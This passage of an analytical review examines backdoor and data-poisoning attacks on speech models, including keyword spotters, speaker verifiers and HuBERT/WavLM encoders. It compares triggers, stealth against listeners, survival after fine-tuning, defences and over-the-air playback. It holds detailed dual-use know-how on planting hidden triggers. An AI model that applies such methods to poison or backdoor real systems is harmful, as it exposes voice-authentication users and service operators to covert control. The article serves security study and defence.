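In *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, the trigger is a slow, regular variation in the loudness or frequency of the whole recording. The aim is to give the model a repeated pattern that a listener would accept as natural, since speech already rises and falls in loudness. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate across four speaker-identification models and two datasets was 97.1–99.2% for the frequency trigger and 94.8–98.0% for the loudness trigger.

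The paper describes its frequency trigger as a change in the frequency of the speech, but also describes the method as multiplying the waveform by a slow wave. This would mainly make the speech louder and quieter, with little effect on its pitch. If the method does work by multiplication, both triggers may be patterns of loudness.

### How do the triggers compare in speaker identification?

Three of these studies tested ECAPA-TDNN on VoxCeleb1, so their results can be compared. *Speed Master* used a poisoning rate of 0.6% for all but its tempo attack, *Modulation-Based Backdoors* used 5%, and *Evil Operation* used 10%.

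| Trigger | 0.6% altered | 5% altered | 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient sound | 98.3% | 98.4% | |
| Ultrasound | 99.9% | 97.5% | |
| Changed speed | 99.3% | 98.3% | |
| Slow frequency variation | | 98.4% | |
| Slow loudness variation | | 95.1% | |
| Appended silence | | | 99.9% |
| Electric-guitar effects | | | 99.99% |
| Altered phase | 69.7% | 63.2% | 98.7% |

Almost any sound or speech trait can act as a trigger. Electric-guitar effects, which are obvious to any listener, work slightly better than a silence too short to notice. Obvious and subtle triggers can predict the label equally reliably, so an attacker chooses between them mainly by whether people or software will notice them.

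The phase trigger, which shifts the timing of some of the sound waves in a recording, is the exception. Its results also show that a comparison can depend heavily on who runs it. Ye and Yan worked on the phase attack, the appended silence and *Speed Master*, so the 98.7% and 69.7% come from related teams. The much lower poisoning rate could explain the difference between those two figures, but it can't explain why Cai and colleagues got only 63.2% with 5% of the data altered. They may have reproduced the attack or trained their model differently.

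In *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, ambient sound worked better as a trigger than the new loudness trigger in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and better than the new frequency trigger in three. The case for the new triggers therefore depends on whether they are harder to notice.

### The comparison on keyword spotters

In the most recent comparison for keyword spotting, published in July 2026, Huang and colleagues tested five earlier triggers and their own on four recent networks (CAM++, ERes2Net, KWS-ViT and EAT-S). Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the number of altered recordings the attack needed to reach its best result.

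| Trigger | ERes2Net | KWS-ViT | EAT-S | CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short noise at any position | 95.3% / 550 | 96.5% / 500 | 95.9% / 550 | 94.8% / 600 |
| Ambient sound | 94.3% / 450 | 93.3% / 450 | 92.1% / 500 | 92.5% / 500 |
| Ultrasound | 95.4% / 400 | 94.9% / 450 | 93.9% / 450 | 93.5% / 500 |
| Raised pitch and hidden burst | 97.1% / 350 | 98.9% / 400 | 98.9% / 450 | 98.2% / 450 |
| Voice changed throughout | 99.1% / 300 | 99.3% / 350 | 98.5% / 350 | 97.3% / 400 |
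| Voice changed in part | 98.9% / 350 | 99.1% / 400 | 98.6% / 400 | 97.5% / 450 |

Changes to the speech itself worked better than added sounds on every network, and usually required fewer altered recordings. This fits the explanation in *PBSM* that a feature spread across a recording gives a model more to learn from. But the success rates differ by only a few percentage points, and even the weakest attack succeeded more than 92% of the time.

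Huang and colleagues introduced a new trigger that changes the voice in only some frames of a recording, whereas voice conversion normally changes the whole recording. Their method takes a pre-trained speech encoder's embeddings of those frames, replaces them with similar embeddings from another speaker and turns the result back into audio. The word stays the same, but part of it has a different voice. Moving the changed part to the beginning, middle or end made no statistically significant difference to the attack.

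Changing only part of the voice is no more effective as a trigger than changing all of it. On each network, the last two rows differ by only one to three of the 1,500 test recordings. Changing part of the voice also required 50 more altered recordings each time, but it may be harder to detect.

The poisoning rate is also somewhat uncertain. Huang and colleagues count 65,000 recordings of ten keywords, so 300 to 600 altered files would be 0.5–0.9% of the data. But they say they followed the set-up in *VSVC*, which describes 65,000 recordings of 30 words and only 23,682 for the ten it used. The version of Speech Commands that Huang and colleagues name has 105,829 recordings of 35 words, or about 3,000 per word, so 65,000 seems too many for ten. If the true total was 23,682, the poisoning rate was 1.3–2.5%, and the attack with 1,350 altered recordings and three triggers used 5.7% of the data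 rather than about 2%.

According to the paper, the experiments also covered speaker verification, but it reports results only for keywords. Its comparison omits accuracy on ordinary commands. The team also tested its method against its own versions of rival attacks. This matters less for the general finding that many triggers work than for claims that one is slightly better than another.

### Several triggers in one model

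An attacker might want several backdoors in one classifier, with a different command for each. Because the triggers and the ordinary task all depend on the same weights, an adjustment that strengthens one backdoor may weaken another or make the classifier less accurate on normal commands.

Huang and colleagues changed the training in two ways to reduce this problem. When an adjustment for a backdoor would undo progress on the ordinary task, their method removes the conflicting part. They also had the model practise learning several triggers so that it would need fewer examples of each. In a test with five triggers, removing the conflicts raised the attack success rate by about two percentage points, and the practice cut the altered recordings needed by about 100 per trigger. A model trained this way could later learn a new voice from 250 to 280 recordings, with a success rate of 97.1–98.5%.

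Yao and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Huang's, used a speech language model, which generates speech from text and can imitate a reference recording. They transcribed ordinary recordings and used the model to generate the same words in a particular voice or emotion, which served as the trigger. One set of triggers was a female voice, a male voice and an angry delivery, and a larger set added sadness and happiness. They tested keyword spotting and what they call speaker verification, but in the second task they counted an attack as successful when the classifier gave the target label, not when the attacker passed as an enrolled user.

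Simply adding more triggers did not work very well. Each one needed 250 to 350 altered recordings, and the success rates were lower than for earlier attacks. After the training was changed to balance the ordinary task against the backdoors, each trigger reached its best result with only 90 to 130 altered recordings, or 390 to 450 in total.

This method can easily produce many different triggers because one system can imitate many voices and emotions. But it needs fewer altered recordings because of how the model is trained, so an attacker who only publishes a poisoned dataset would not get this benefit.

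### Can people hear the triggers?

A developer might notice a trigger when listening to the altered recordings before training, or a person might hear it when the attacker uses it. Most studies test how isolated recordings sound, which is only part of either situation.

| Trigger | Evidence that it is inconspicuous |
|---|---|
| Ultrasound | Limits of human hearing and the researchers' own listening |
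| Raised pitch and hidden burst | 20 volunteers, each hearing 20 altered recordings |
| Changed voice in *VSVC* | 20 students, each hearing 10 altered and 10 ordinary recordings |
| Changed voice in *Fake the Real* | 10 listeners, each hearing 10 pairs of recordings, and an automatic quality score |
| Generated voices and emotions | 10 listeners, each hearing 30 pairs of recordings, and an audio language model |
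| Slow changes in loudness or frequency | 30 volunteers, judging five recordings from each attack |
| Changed speed | Two automatic quality scores for 1,000 recordings |
| Appended silence | Two programs that detect speech, and a page of samples |
| Real emotional speech | An argument that emotion is natural |
| Voice changed in part | Assertion |

*VSVC* has the strongest design because its volunteers heard both kinds of recording and tried to tell them apart. The paper reports that none of the 20 volunteers could, but it does not give the number of correct answers. Someone guessing would get about ten out of 20 right, and the 400 answers together could have revealed a small ability to tell the difference.

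In *PBSM*, 20 volunteers listened to altered recordings. Nineteen found them natural and intelligible, one found a few unintelligible, and nobody noticed the hidden burst. This is reasonable evidence that masking worked, but weaker evidence that listeners would not notice the raised pitch, because without the original recordings for comparison they might have taken a higher voice for a different person's.

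In *Fake the Real*, listeners heard each recording before and after conversion, and none found anything abnormal. An automatic program also rated the converted speech well. Ye and colleagues attribute this partly to the conversion software improving the audio. In a dataset of noisy YouTube clips like VoxCeleb, a developer who compared the recordings might notice that the converted ones were unusually clean.

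Small panels can miss a good deal. If 14% of people would notice a trigger, the chance that none of 20 listeners does is

0.86²⁰ = 0.05

If 26% of people would notice a trigger, there is still about a 5% chance that none of ten listeners will. A sizeable minority of people could therefore hear a trigger that no listener in such a test noticed, especially if the listeners did not know what to listen for.

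Automatic scores have a different weakness. They measure quality, and a clear recording can still sound odd enough to make a listener suspicious. In *Speed Master*, one program gave a score above 3 to 974 of 1,000 unaltered recordings, 913 with changed tempo and 751 with changed speed. Another program found smaller differences, with counts of 925, 886 and 845 in the same order. Tempo changes lowered quality less than speed changes by both measures.

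Yao and colleagues asked ten listeners about naturalness and meaning, and used an audio language model to check whether the generated speech had the intended voice or emotion. The model's check shows that the trigger is recognisable, which helps the attack, but it doesn't show that people would overlook the trigger. Listeners may notice an angry voice right away even if it sounds natural.

The evidence that ultrasonic triggers are inaudible is mostly that people can't hear frequencies that high. But when Koffas and colleagues played altered recordings loudly, they noticed a faint click at the start of the pulse. They thought the click would be hard to hear for someone not expecting it, but did not test this with other listeners.

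*Evil Operation* tested the appended silence with programs that separate speech from silence. The programs failed to identify the added audio, but this didn't test whether people could hear it. The claim that people can't hear it is plausible for a silence much shorter than a syllable, and less certain for the version that repeats a piece of speech.

Huang and colleagues say their samples sound natural but give the least evidence for it. They criticise earlier triggers because quality-scoring programs or speaker models could detect them, yet they report no listening test or quality score for their own partly changed voice. A word that switches voice halfway through might sound stranger than one spoken in a different voice throughout.

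### The label can give the recording away

Even when the trigger is inaudible, the false label may make a poisoned recording easy to spot in the training data. In a keyword dataset, a developer who plays a file labelled "stop" may hear someone say "go". None of the listening tests asked volunteers to compare a recording with its label.

Finding such a file does not require listening to the whole dataset. If 1% of recordings have the wrong label, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 300 is

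1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

The developer might dismiss one or two errors as ordinary mistakes, which public datasets also contain. Several errors with the same label would be more suspicious.

Wrong labels are harder to hear in speaker identification. A listener who doesn't know the people in a dataset can't easily tell that a recording is labelled with the wrong speaker, although comparing it with the target speaker's other recordings would often reveal a different voice. The same comparison would often expose relabelled emotional speech, even when the emotion sounds natural.

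An attacker could avoid this by altering only recordings that already belong to the target and leaving their labels unchanged. The attacker then has fewer recordings to alter, and the model can learn to recognise the target's ordinary speech without using the trigger. *Speed Master* reports that its attack performs poorly under these conditions.

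## Does a backdoor survive when the victim fine-tunes the model?

Most of the success rates in the last section were measured right after poisoning. A company that downloads a poisoned model will often fine-tune it on clean recordings before using it, either to adapt the model to its task or as a precaution. Whether this removes the backdoor depends on which weights the fine-tuning changes and what the trigger is meant to do.

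Researchers use "fine-tuning" both for training a new head on a frozen encoder and for changing the encoder's weights, which makes their claims hard to compare.

### Training a head on a frozen encoder

An encoder such as HuBERT is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024), a later and larger version of the *SUPERB* benchmark, describes a standard way to build on such a stack. The head receives a mixture of all the layers:

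h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_L h_L

h₁ to h_L are the outputs of the L layers, and w₁ to w_L set how much each layer contributes. Training adjusts w₁ to w_L and the head's weights, but nothing inside the encoder. For speaker verification, Yang and colleagues replace the single linear layer used for simpler tasks with an x-vector network, a larger head that turns the mixture into a speaker embedding.

Training only the head on clean recordings cannot remove a backdoor from the frozen encoder. The encoder's output for a recording with the trigger is the same before and after this training. Only the head's response to that output can change, and clean recordings give the head no examples of triggered audio. The attack may still fail if the head does not use the features that the trigger alters, or maps them to a different output than the attacker intended.

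An attacker who only wants the system to fail can avoid most of this uncertainty by making the encoder give the same output v for every triggered recording. Any head g the victim trains will then give the same answer, g(v), for every speaker and every word in those recordings, because the encoder has discarded the information needed to tell them apart.

### A siren that disables tasks the attacker never saw

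Yun and colleagues based their attack, the Foundation Acoustic model Backdoor (FAB), on this principle. They trained an encoder to move the embedding of any recording that contains the trigger towards one fixed vector. At the same time, they continued the encoder's usual training on ordinary speech so that its other embeddings would remain useful. The attack can work against keyword spotters, verifiers and transcription services because they all depend on differences between recordings.

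The team tested nine tasks with two encoders, a published WavLM model and a HuBERT model they pre-trained themselves. The table gives their HuBERT results for four of the tasks, with a siren as the trigger. The clean encoder is the same HuBERT model before the attack.

| Task and measure | Clean encoder | Clean encoder with siren | Backdoored encoder | Backdoored encoder with siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
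| Speaker verification, equal error rate | 5.8% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |
| Speaker identification, accuracy | 81.9% | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Keyword spotting, accuracy | 95.7% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Emotion recognition, accuracy | 62.0% | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |

On the clean encoder, the siren lowered accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points and raised the verification error by 0.3, so the backdoor accounts for almost all of the damage. The results were similar for WavLM, where the siren cut keyword accuracy from 93.9% to 25.0% and speaker identification accuracy from 70.2% to 3.1%.

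Triggered recordings still influence the encoder's output, though too little for the systems to be of practical use. The triggered scores are all somewhat better than chance, which would be 8.3% accuracy for twelve keyword classes of equal size, 25% accuracy for four emotions, and a 50% equal error rate for speaker verification.

FAB disables a task and does not impersonate anyone. The 31.3% equal error rate was measured at a threshold chosen for the triggered audio, whereas a working service keeps its existing threshold. The siren moves the embedding of the login audio towards a point unrelated to any particular customer, so the service would most likely reject the rightful user. Yun and colleagues did not measure how often a stranger could pass as a chosen person.

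### Did the encoder stay frozen?

Yun and colleagues write that their backdoors survive fine-tuning, but for the speaker and keyword tasks they almost certainly trained only new heads on frozen encoders, so the table's figures for those tasks don't show whether the backdoor would survive further training of the encoder. They followed the *SUPERB* recipes, which freeze the encoder, for every task except speech recognition. They also remark that developers don't usually fine-tune a whole encoder for the other tasks.

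This still covers a common way to build a service, and the result is bad news for anyone who does it. But it gives little evidence about what happens when a company adapts the encoder's own weights to verify speakers or recognise commands, as some of the public tutorials described earlier teach developers to do.

A careful developer might also have noticed the backdoor before launch, because it lowered accuracy even on audio without a trigger. Speaker identification accuracy fell from 81.9% with the clean HuBERT encoder to 76.9% with the encoder backdoored with a siren, 74.1% with a flute, 72.9% with an oboe and 70.2% with a barking dog. Accuracy on keywords fell much less, by at most 1.7 percentage points.

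The paper describes ordinary performance as preserved partly because of the scale it uses. If m is a system's result, b the result from a plain spectrogram and r the result from the clean encoder, then for accuracy

score = (m − b) / (r − b)

In speaker identification, b is close to zero, so the siren model scores 76.9 / 81.9 = 0.94 and the dog model 0.86. Both are fairly near 1, the clean encoder's score. With the same head, however, the poisoned encoders make five to twelve more mistakes per hundred recordings than the original. A developer who had only a poisoned copy would have no baseline against which to notice the difference.

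### Which layers hold the speaker's identity?

Because the head can draw on every layer, where the backdoor takes effect matters. HuBERT's base version has an initial stage that processes the waveform, followed by 12 layers. In the main experiments, the attack disrupted the fourth layer and, through it, all the later ones. Yun and colleagues then repeated the attack at other positions.

When they disrupted the sixth layer instead, the siren barely reduced speaker identification accuracy, from 71.3% to 70.7%, and raised the verification error only from 5.9% to 10.5%. When they disrupted the last layer, identification accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.3% and the verification error rose from 5.7% to 7.3%. Speech recognition got at least 96% of words wrong in all three cases.

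The likely reason is that the speaker heads could still use the undisturbed layers below. They can do without the last layer, and mostly without the sixth, but not without the fourth and everything after it. Speech recognition in these experiments depended on the end of the stack, so a disruption in any earlier layer could ruin it.

Other studies of clean encoders also find speaker information mainly in the lower layers. *Large-scale Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning for Automatic Speaker Verification* (2021) trained verification heads on a mixture of layers and found that the lower ones received more weight. It attributes this to the encoders' pre-training, which is closer to speech recognition than to speaker recognition. *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026) compared the outputs of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM with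 measured properties of each voice. Most of the correlations were strongest in the early layers, with the exception of pitch in WavLM. In *INSPIRE* (2026), a benchmark for finding recordings that match an instruction, the lower to middle layers of the large HuBERT and WavLM models scored highest on a test of speaker information.

However, comparing the attacks does not cleanly show what each layer of the encoder does. Disrupting the third layer had little effect on verification or keywords, but disrupting the second or fourth did a lot of damage. On audio without the siren, attacks on the first and second layers also cut speaker identification accuracy to about 33%, but verification remained as good as before. The verifier's larger head may have recovered information that a single linear layer could not use.

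The 2021 verification study suggests that developers could discard the higher layers of large encoders to save memory. This would also remove a backdoor that affected only those layers. It would not help against FAB's main version, which disrupts the layers a verifier needs most.

### Can a poisoned encoder carry over a chosen answer?

FAB only has to destroy information, but an attacker who wants a particular answer needs the victim's newly trained parts to map the triggered embedding to that answer. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested how often this happens.

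The attacked system was a speech language model, which answers written questions about a recording. An encoder, WavLM-Large, processes the audio. A small network called the connector converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The trigger was the click of a typewriter. One attack was meant to make the system describe the speaker as angry, and another to make it transcribe any speech as one fixed sentence.

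When all three parts were trained on poisoned data, the emotion attack succeeded 93.7% of the time and the transcription attack 99.2%. The team then froze one poisoned part and trained the other two on clean data, as a developer might after downloading a single component.

| Poisoned part that the victim reuses | Emotion attack | Transcription attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 63.5% | 0% |
| Connector | 19.1% | 0% |
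| Language model | 17.2% | 0% |

The two low figures for emotion are close to what chance would produce. The recordings come from actors performing six emotions, so a system that used every label equally often would answer "angry" 16.7% of the time. That baseline is right if the test included recordings of angry speech. If the test excluded them, the baseline would be lower. Clean accuracy with the poisoned connector was 69.2%, so if the errors were spread evenly over the five wrong labels, the system would label about 6% of the other recordings "angry". In that case, the two low figures would mean the backdoor still had a weak effect. Fortier and colleagues do not report the rate for a system without a backdoor, but 63.5% is far above either baseline.

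Backdoors that changed the speaker's apparent gender or age failed in the same test with the poisoned encoder. To find out where the attacks failed, the team compared embeddings of the same recordings with and without the click. A cosine similarity of 1 means the click made no difference. At the output of the poisoned encoder, the similarity was 0.62 for the transcription attack and between 0.77 and 0.87 for the others. At the output of the clean connector, the pairs were almost identical for transcription, gender and age. For emotion, the similarity was 0.93, so part of the change had passed through the connector.

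Fortier and colleagues suspect that clean training erases a backdoor when the attacker's answer plainly contradicts the recording. Emotion is more ambiguous. The same sentence could sound fearful to one listener and angry to another, so clean training may have pushed the connector less strongly away from the false answer.

This explanation is incomplete, because the clean data contained no clicks and so the connector was never trained on the contradiction. The poisoned encoder may instead have learned to represent a click in the same way as real anger. Any new component that learned to detect anger in the encoder's output would then also respond to the click. A fixed sentence is different, because clean speech rarely or never contains it, so the new connector had little or no data from which to learn the signal that represented it.

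Despite the 0% in the reuse test, an encoder could still carry a transcription backdoor into a clean system. In a separate experiment, only the encoder trained on poisoned data while a clean connector and language model stayed frozen, and the attack succeeded 95.9% of the time. An encoder can therefore learn to produce the false sentence by itself if the parts after it stay the same. In the reuse test, the encoder had learned the attack together with the other two parts, which the victim then replaced.

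These results apply to a developer who freezes a poisoned encoder and trains new parts on top. But the new parts were much larger than a *SUPERB* head, and the victim's clean recordings came from the same collection as the attacker's poisoned ones. A company with its own recordings of emotional speech might train a connector that responds differently. The study did not include speaker verification, speaker identification or keyword spotting.

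### What changes when the encoder's weights move?

If the victim fine-tunes the encoder too, the backdoor can fade. Clean fine-tuning drops the part of the training loss that rewarded the attacker's chosen output, but doesn't penalize that output. The weights that detect the trigger change only as a side effect of training on clean speech. If the model already does well on that speech, the changes are small and may barely affect the backdoor. A new task, more varied data or longer training changes the weights more and is more likely to disrupt it.

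FAB's speech recognition experiments are consistent with this. The usual procedure was to train the system for 25,000 steps on ten hours of labelled speech. After this training, the backdoored system's word error rate, the share of words transcribed incorrectly, was 11.4% without the siren and 98.4% with it. With the clean encoder, the error rate on audio containing the siren was 14.4%.

Even a fairly intricate rule survived this procedure in another test, where the trigger was a beep followed by a bark. The backdoored system got 81.9% of words wrong when the two sounds played in that order, but only 12.5% when the bark came first, and no more than 14.9% with either sound alone.

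Not every attack of this type lasted as well. Yun and colleagues adapted an earlier text-model attack, which also gives triggered inputs a fixed representation. After fine-tuning, its trigger produced a word error rate of 59.4%, and the system's ordinary error rate rose from 11.4% to 14.2%.

The team then fine-tuned for much longer, changing all the weights of the encoder and the head. They took 80,000 steps instead of 25,000 and processed four times as much audio in each step, so the training took about

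(80,000 / 25,000) × 4 = 12.8

times as long. With at least 80 hours of labelled speech, the word error rate with the siren fell below 20%. This largely removed the effect, given that a clean encoder in the usual set-up made 14.4% errors on the same kind of audio. The figure of 80 hours is not a general safety limit, however. A backdoor that the team had trained on more speech held out better when the victim had 60 hours or less, although it too faded with more data.

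Yun and colleagues consider this defence impractical for most tasks, partly because they think only speech recognition has enough labelled data. That is doubtful for speaker verification, since 80 hours would require only 48 seconds of speech from each of VoxCeleb2's 5,994 training speakers. Their point fits keyword spotting better, since the larger version of Speech Commands has 105,829 one-second recordings, or about 29 hours in total.

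The extra computing time also depends on the starting point. One of the public keyword examples mentioned earlier takes 14 minutes on a single graphics processor, and 12.8 times that is about three hours. A small company could run that, but nobody knows whether it would work, because the long fine-tuning was tested only on speech recognition and not on a verifier or keyword spotter built on a FAB encoder.

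### Clean fine-tuning when a person's voice is the trigger

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence from transcription models. The trigger is a chosen person's natural voice. Whenever that person speaks, the model writes a fixed phrase instead of their words, but it still transcribes other people.

The researchers fine-tuned two backdoored models, Whisper-medium (a transcription model) and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B (a language model that accepts audio directly), on clean speech. They used either VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, or VoxCeleb recordings that included or excluded the person whose voice was the trigger. Each cell below gives the attack success rates for two target speakers, always in the same order.

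| Clean data for fine-tuning | Whisper-medium | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4%, 66.4% | 41.8%, 50.9% |
| VoxPopuli | 2.3%, 0% | 19.2%, 45.7% |
| VoxCeleb without the target speaker | 0%, 0% | 2.8%, 30.2% |
| VoxCeleb with the target speaker | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Almost any further training removed the backdoor from Whisper. In Qwen, fine-tuning on VoxPopuli reduced the average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%, and it made little difference for the second speaker. The one dataset that worked for both speakers included the target's own recordings with correct transcripts. Those recordings contain the trigger, so training on them directly teaches the model that the attacker's phrase is wrong. A victim who doesn't know whose voice is the trigger could include them only by luck.

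Krčo and colleagues write that the backdoor does not survive clean fine-tuning. That is a fair summary for Whisper, but it overstates how well fine-tuning removes the backdoor from Qwen. They say their sample is too small to explain the difference between the two speakers. It is also unclear why the two models differ, since both their designs and their training are different.

This experiment covers developers who fine-tune a downloaded model before using it. A company that uses the poisoned Whisper without fine-tuning it gets no such protection. The results may also be relevant to classifiers, because developers build some of them on Whisper's encoder. But a new classifier would not produce transcripts, so the attacker's phrase could not appear, and the study did not test whether the voice would affect the classifier in other ways.

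### Clean training of a poisoned classifier

A victim may also receive a complete classifier and continue training it on clean examples of the same task. This makes the backdoor harder to remove than when the victim adapts the model to a new task, because the poisoned classifier already labels most of the clean examples correctly.

Ye and colleagues tested clean fine-tuning on two of the models they had attacked with converted voices. It cut the attack's success by about half on a keyword spotter but had only a minor effect on the speaker identification model RawNet3, even after 20 passes through the data. They suggest that a speaker model treats the converted voice and the target speaker as one identity, and that clean training does not separate them. The two models also differed in design and training recordings, so the task may not be the only reason for the different results.

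*Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2023) repeated the test on keyword spotters with two triggers from the last section (the converted voice and the raised pitch with its hidden burst). The defender had 10% of the clean training data. Attack success rates fell as fine-tuning continued, but the backdoors remained. In *DRL-CLBA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) also report strong resistance to fine-tuning for an attack on speech classifiers that leaves every label in the poisoned data correct.

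All of these tests come from teams presenting a new attack, who had little reason to look for the most effective way to fine-tune. A defender who tried more settings might do better.

In *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025) studied how to defend keyword-spotting models, although the title refers to speech recognition. They first switched off individual units in poisoned networks to see which ones the backdoor relied on. On most clean recordings, those units had larger gradients than the units that served only the ordinary task, meaning that a slight change to their weights would change the loss more.

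Their method adds this quantity to the loss during clean fine-tuning:

new loss = L + λ × ‖∇L‖

L is the ordinary loss on clean recordings, ‖∇L‖ is the overall size of its gradient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty encourages training to alter the units with large gradients, even though the defender has no triggered recordings to identify them. In each case the defender had 5% of the clean training data. The table gives averages over the two to five attacks the team tried on each network, using ten keywords.

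| Network | Attack success before and after | Accuracy on clean commands before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.7%, 9.7% | 94.5%, 90.4% |
| LSTM | 94.9%, 10.9% | 94.8%, 87.1% |
| Small convolutional network | 99.6%, 32.2% | 90.6%, 80.6% |
| KWT | 96.0%, 16.6% | 91.3%, 84.3% |
| EAT | 99.5%, 2.9% | 95.5%, 95.1% |

This is a much larger reduction than Ye and colleagues saw, and it required few clean recordings. However, some attacks succeeded well above the average rate even after the defence, including one on the small convolutional network (48.3%) and one on the LSTM (33.1%). The main comparison is with a method that removes units from the network before fine-tuning it, and that method did badly. Without a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 5% of the data, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

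Zhou and colleagues could measure the attack success rate because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A developer who suspects a downloaded keyword spotter can measure only its accuracy on clean commands. On the small convolutional network, the developer would see accuracy fall by ten percentage points but could not tell that the trigger still worked about a third of the time.

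## Do the attacks work through loudspeakers and telephone lines?

Most backdoor experiments feed a digital file straight into the model, but a caller to a bank can't do that. The caller has to speak the trigger or play it through a loudspeaker into a microphone, and the sound may then travel through a telephone network. The loudspeaker, room, microphone and network each change the sound, so a model that learned to respond to the original trigger may not respond to the altered one.

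### What changes a sound on its way to the model?

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Devil in the Room*, describe the effect of a room with a standard formula:

received sound = h ∗ s + n

Here s is the sound that leaves the loudspeaker, n is background noise, and h is the room's impulse response, the pattern of echoes that follows a single click. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which here means adding up delayed and weakened copies of s. If a room returned just one echo, a spoken word would reach the microphone overlapped by a fainter copy of itself. Real rooms return many echoes, which blur any short or precisely timed sound.

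The table lists the main changes and the triggers each is most likely to damage. Most of the last column is inferred from how the triggers work, because few studies have tested these effects separately.

| Stage | Effect on the sound | Triggers most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker | Reproduces very high and very low frequencies poorly | Ultrasound |
| Room echo | Adds delayed copies | Clicks, short bursts, altered phase |
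| Background noise | Covers quiet sounds | Quiet tones, ultrasound |
| Microphone sampling | Loses frequencies above half the sampling rate | Ultrasound |
| Telephone band | Removes sound below about 300 Hz and above about 3,400 Hz | Ultrasound, high-pitched noises, some of a voice's timbre |
| Compression | Preserves intelligible speech and approximates the rest | Altered phase, birdsong, music |
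| Voice activity detection | Discards stretches without speech | Appended silence, sounds between words |

Ultrasound cannot pass through an ordinary telephone line at any volume. It lies above 20,000 Hz, nearly six times the highest frequency the line carries, so the network removes it before the audio reaches the bank's computer.

Triggers that change the speech itself should survive better. A man's vocal cords often vibrate only 100 to 150 times a second, which is below the telephone band, but people can still judge his pitch over the phone from the higher frequencies in his voice. A model can in principle use the same information, so a raised pitch might still work as a trigger. Slow or angry speech also remains recognisable over the phone.

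Limiting audio to the telephone band can still weaken a trigger that consists of a voice. Krčo and colleagues tested their backdoor that responds to one person's natural speech on Whisper-medium, with several kinds of simulated distortion. The attack succeeded 90.2% of the time on clean audio, 83.5% with added echo, 81.4% with added noise and 53.2% when they kept only the telephone band. The result on clean audio varied by about 14 percentage points between training runs, so the effects of echo and noise may be small. Keeping only the telephone band lowered the success rate much more, probably because some of the detail that distinguishes one voice from another lies above 3,400 Hz.

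Chen and colleagues, who used a room's echo as the trigger, got a different result when they filtered recordings in software. Even when they kept only the frequencies from 500 to 3,000 Hz, the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on a keyword spotter and more than 99% of the time on a speaker identification model. An echo affects every frequency in the speech, so the trigger remains in the frequencies that the filter keeps.

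Voice activity detection, which separates speech from other sounds, can stop some triggers even though it isn't designed to detect backdoors. Krčo and colleagues note that it reduced the effect of an attack by Bartolini and colleagues, which used environmental sounds to alter Whisper's transcripts. It would be less useful against a sound that overlaps the speech, because the system keeps both.

### Playing triggers across a room

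Koffas and colleagues tested their ultrasonic trigger on a Huawei P9 Lite phone. They put a poisoned model in a demonstration app that recognises ten spoken words. They played the trigger from a laptop and inexpensive home-cinema speakers, with the phone right beside the source or 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres away. They ran each experiment 15 times.

The home-cinema speakers activated the backdoor more than 80% of the time at up to one metre. The laptop did so reliably only when the phone was beside it. With 15 runs, "more than 80%" means at least 13 successes, which is compatible with a true rate of about 60%. The researchers write that the trigger worked only in silence because it was too quiet to overcome their speech, but they also report that success increased when the user spoke softly, so it may occasionally have worked over speech. A trigger that needs silence can still make a device act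 on a command nobody gave, but it can't change a command someone is speaking.

Yun and colleagues tested FAB, their attack that makes an encoder discard the information in any recording that contains a siren. They played 204 speech samples through an iPad Pro and recorded them with a MacBook Pro one metre away. In the most realistic version, one loudspeaker played the speech while another, one metre from the microphone on the opposite side, played the siren. The table shows the share of words that two speech recognition systems got wrong.

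| How the audio reached the system | Unpoisoned encoder | Backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, no siren | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| Digital, with siren | 13.8% | 99.9% |
| Played aloud, no siren | 15.3% | 16.6% |
| Played aloud with siren, one loudspeaker | 25.1% | 80.7% |
| Played aloud with siren, two loudspeakers | 24.8% | 82.7% |

With two loudspeakers, the backdoor added about 58 percentage points to the error rate, compared with 86 in the digital test. The siren itself caused the rest of the increase, since it raised even the unpoisoned system's error rate by 9.5 points when played aloud and 2.6 in the digital test. The team had made the siren about as loud as the speech in the room. People are used to sirens outside, but would probably notice one that loud indoors.

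The physical test is good evidence that the FAB trigger still works after being played through a loudspeaker in a room and recorded with a microphone. However, the test covered only speech recognition, and the digital results suggest that speaker verification is harder to disrupt completely.

Guo and colleagues tested the *MasterKey* attack on speaker verifiers over the air. The trigger is synthetic speech in a voice close to the average of many speakers. They played it through a SADA D6 loudspeaker and recorded it on an iPhone 12 at distances from 0.2 to 1 metre. They compared the recordings with the voiceprints of 310 people enrolled in each of four poisoned models. Most success rates were above 80%, and distance made little difference.

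This test was smaller than its 310 people suggest, because each recording of the trigger provides 310 comparisons from a single playback across the room. The paper reports that the team repeated the playback but not how many times, and it describes only one loudspeaker and one phone.

The room also seems to have had little effect. The sound level fell from 79 decibels at 0.2 metres to 65 at one metre. In open air, moving five times as far from a small source lowers the level by

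20 × log₁₀(5) = 14 decibels

which is exactly the drop that Guo and colleagues measured. Strong echoes would have made the level fall more slowly, so most of the sound probably reached the phone directly. The test is reasonable for an attacker who holds a loudspeaker near a phone, but it doesn't show what would happen across a living room.

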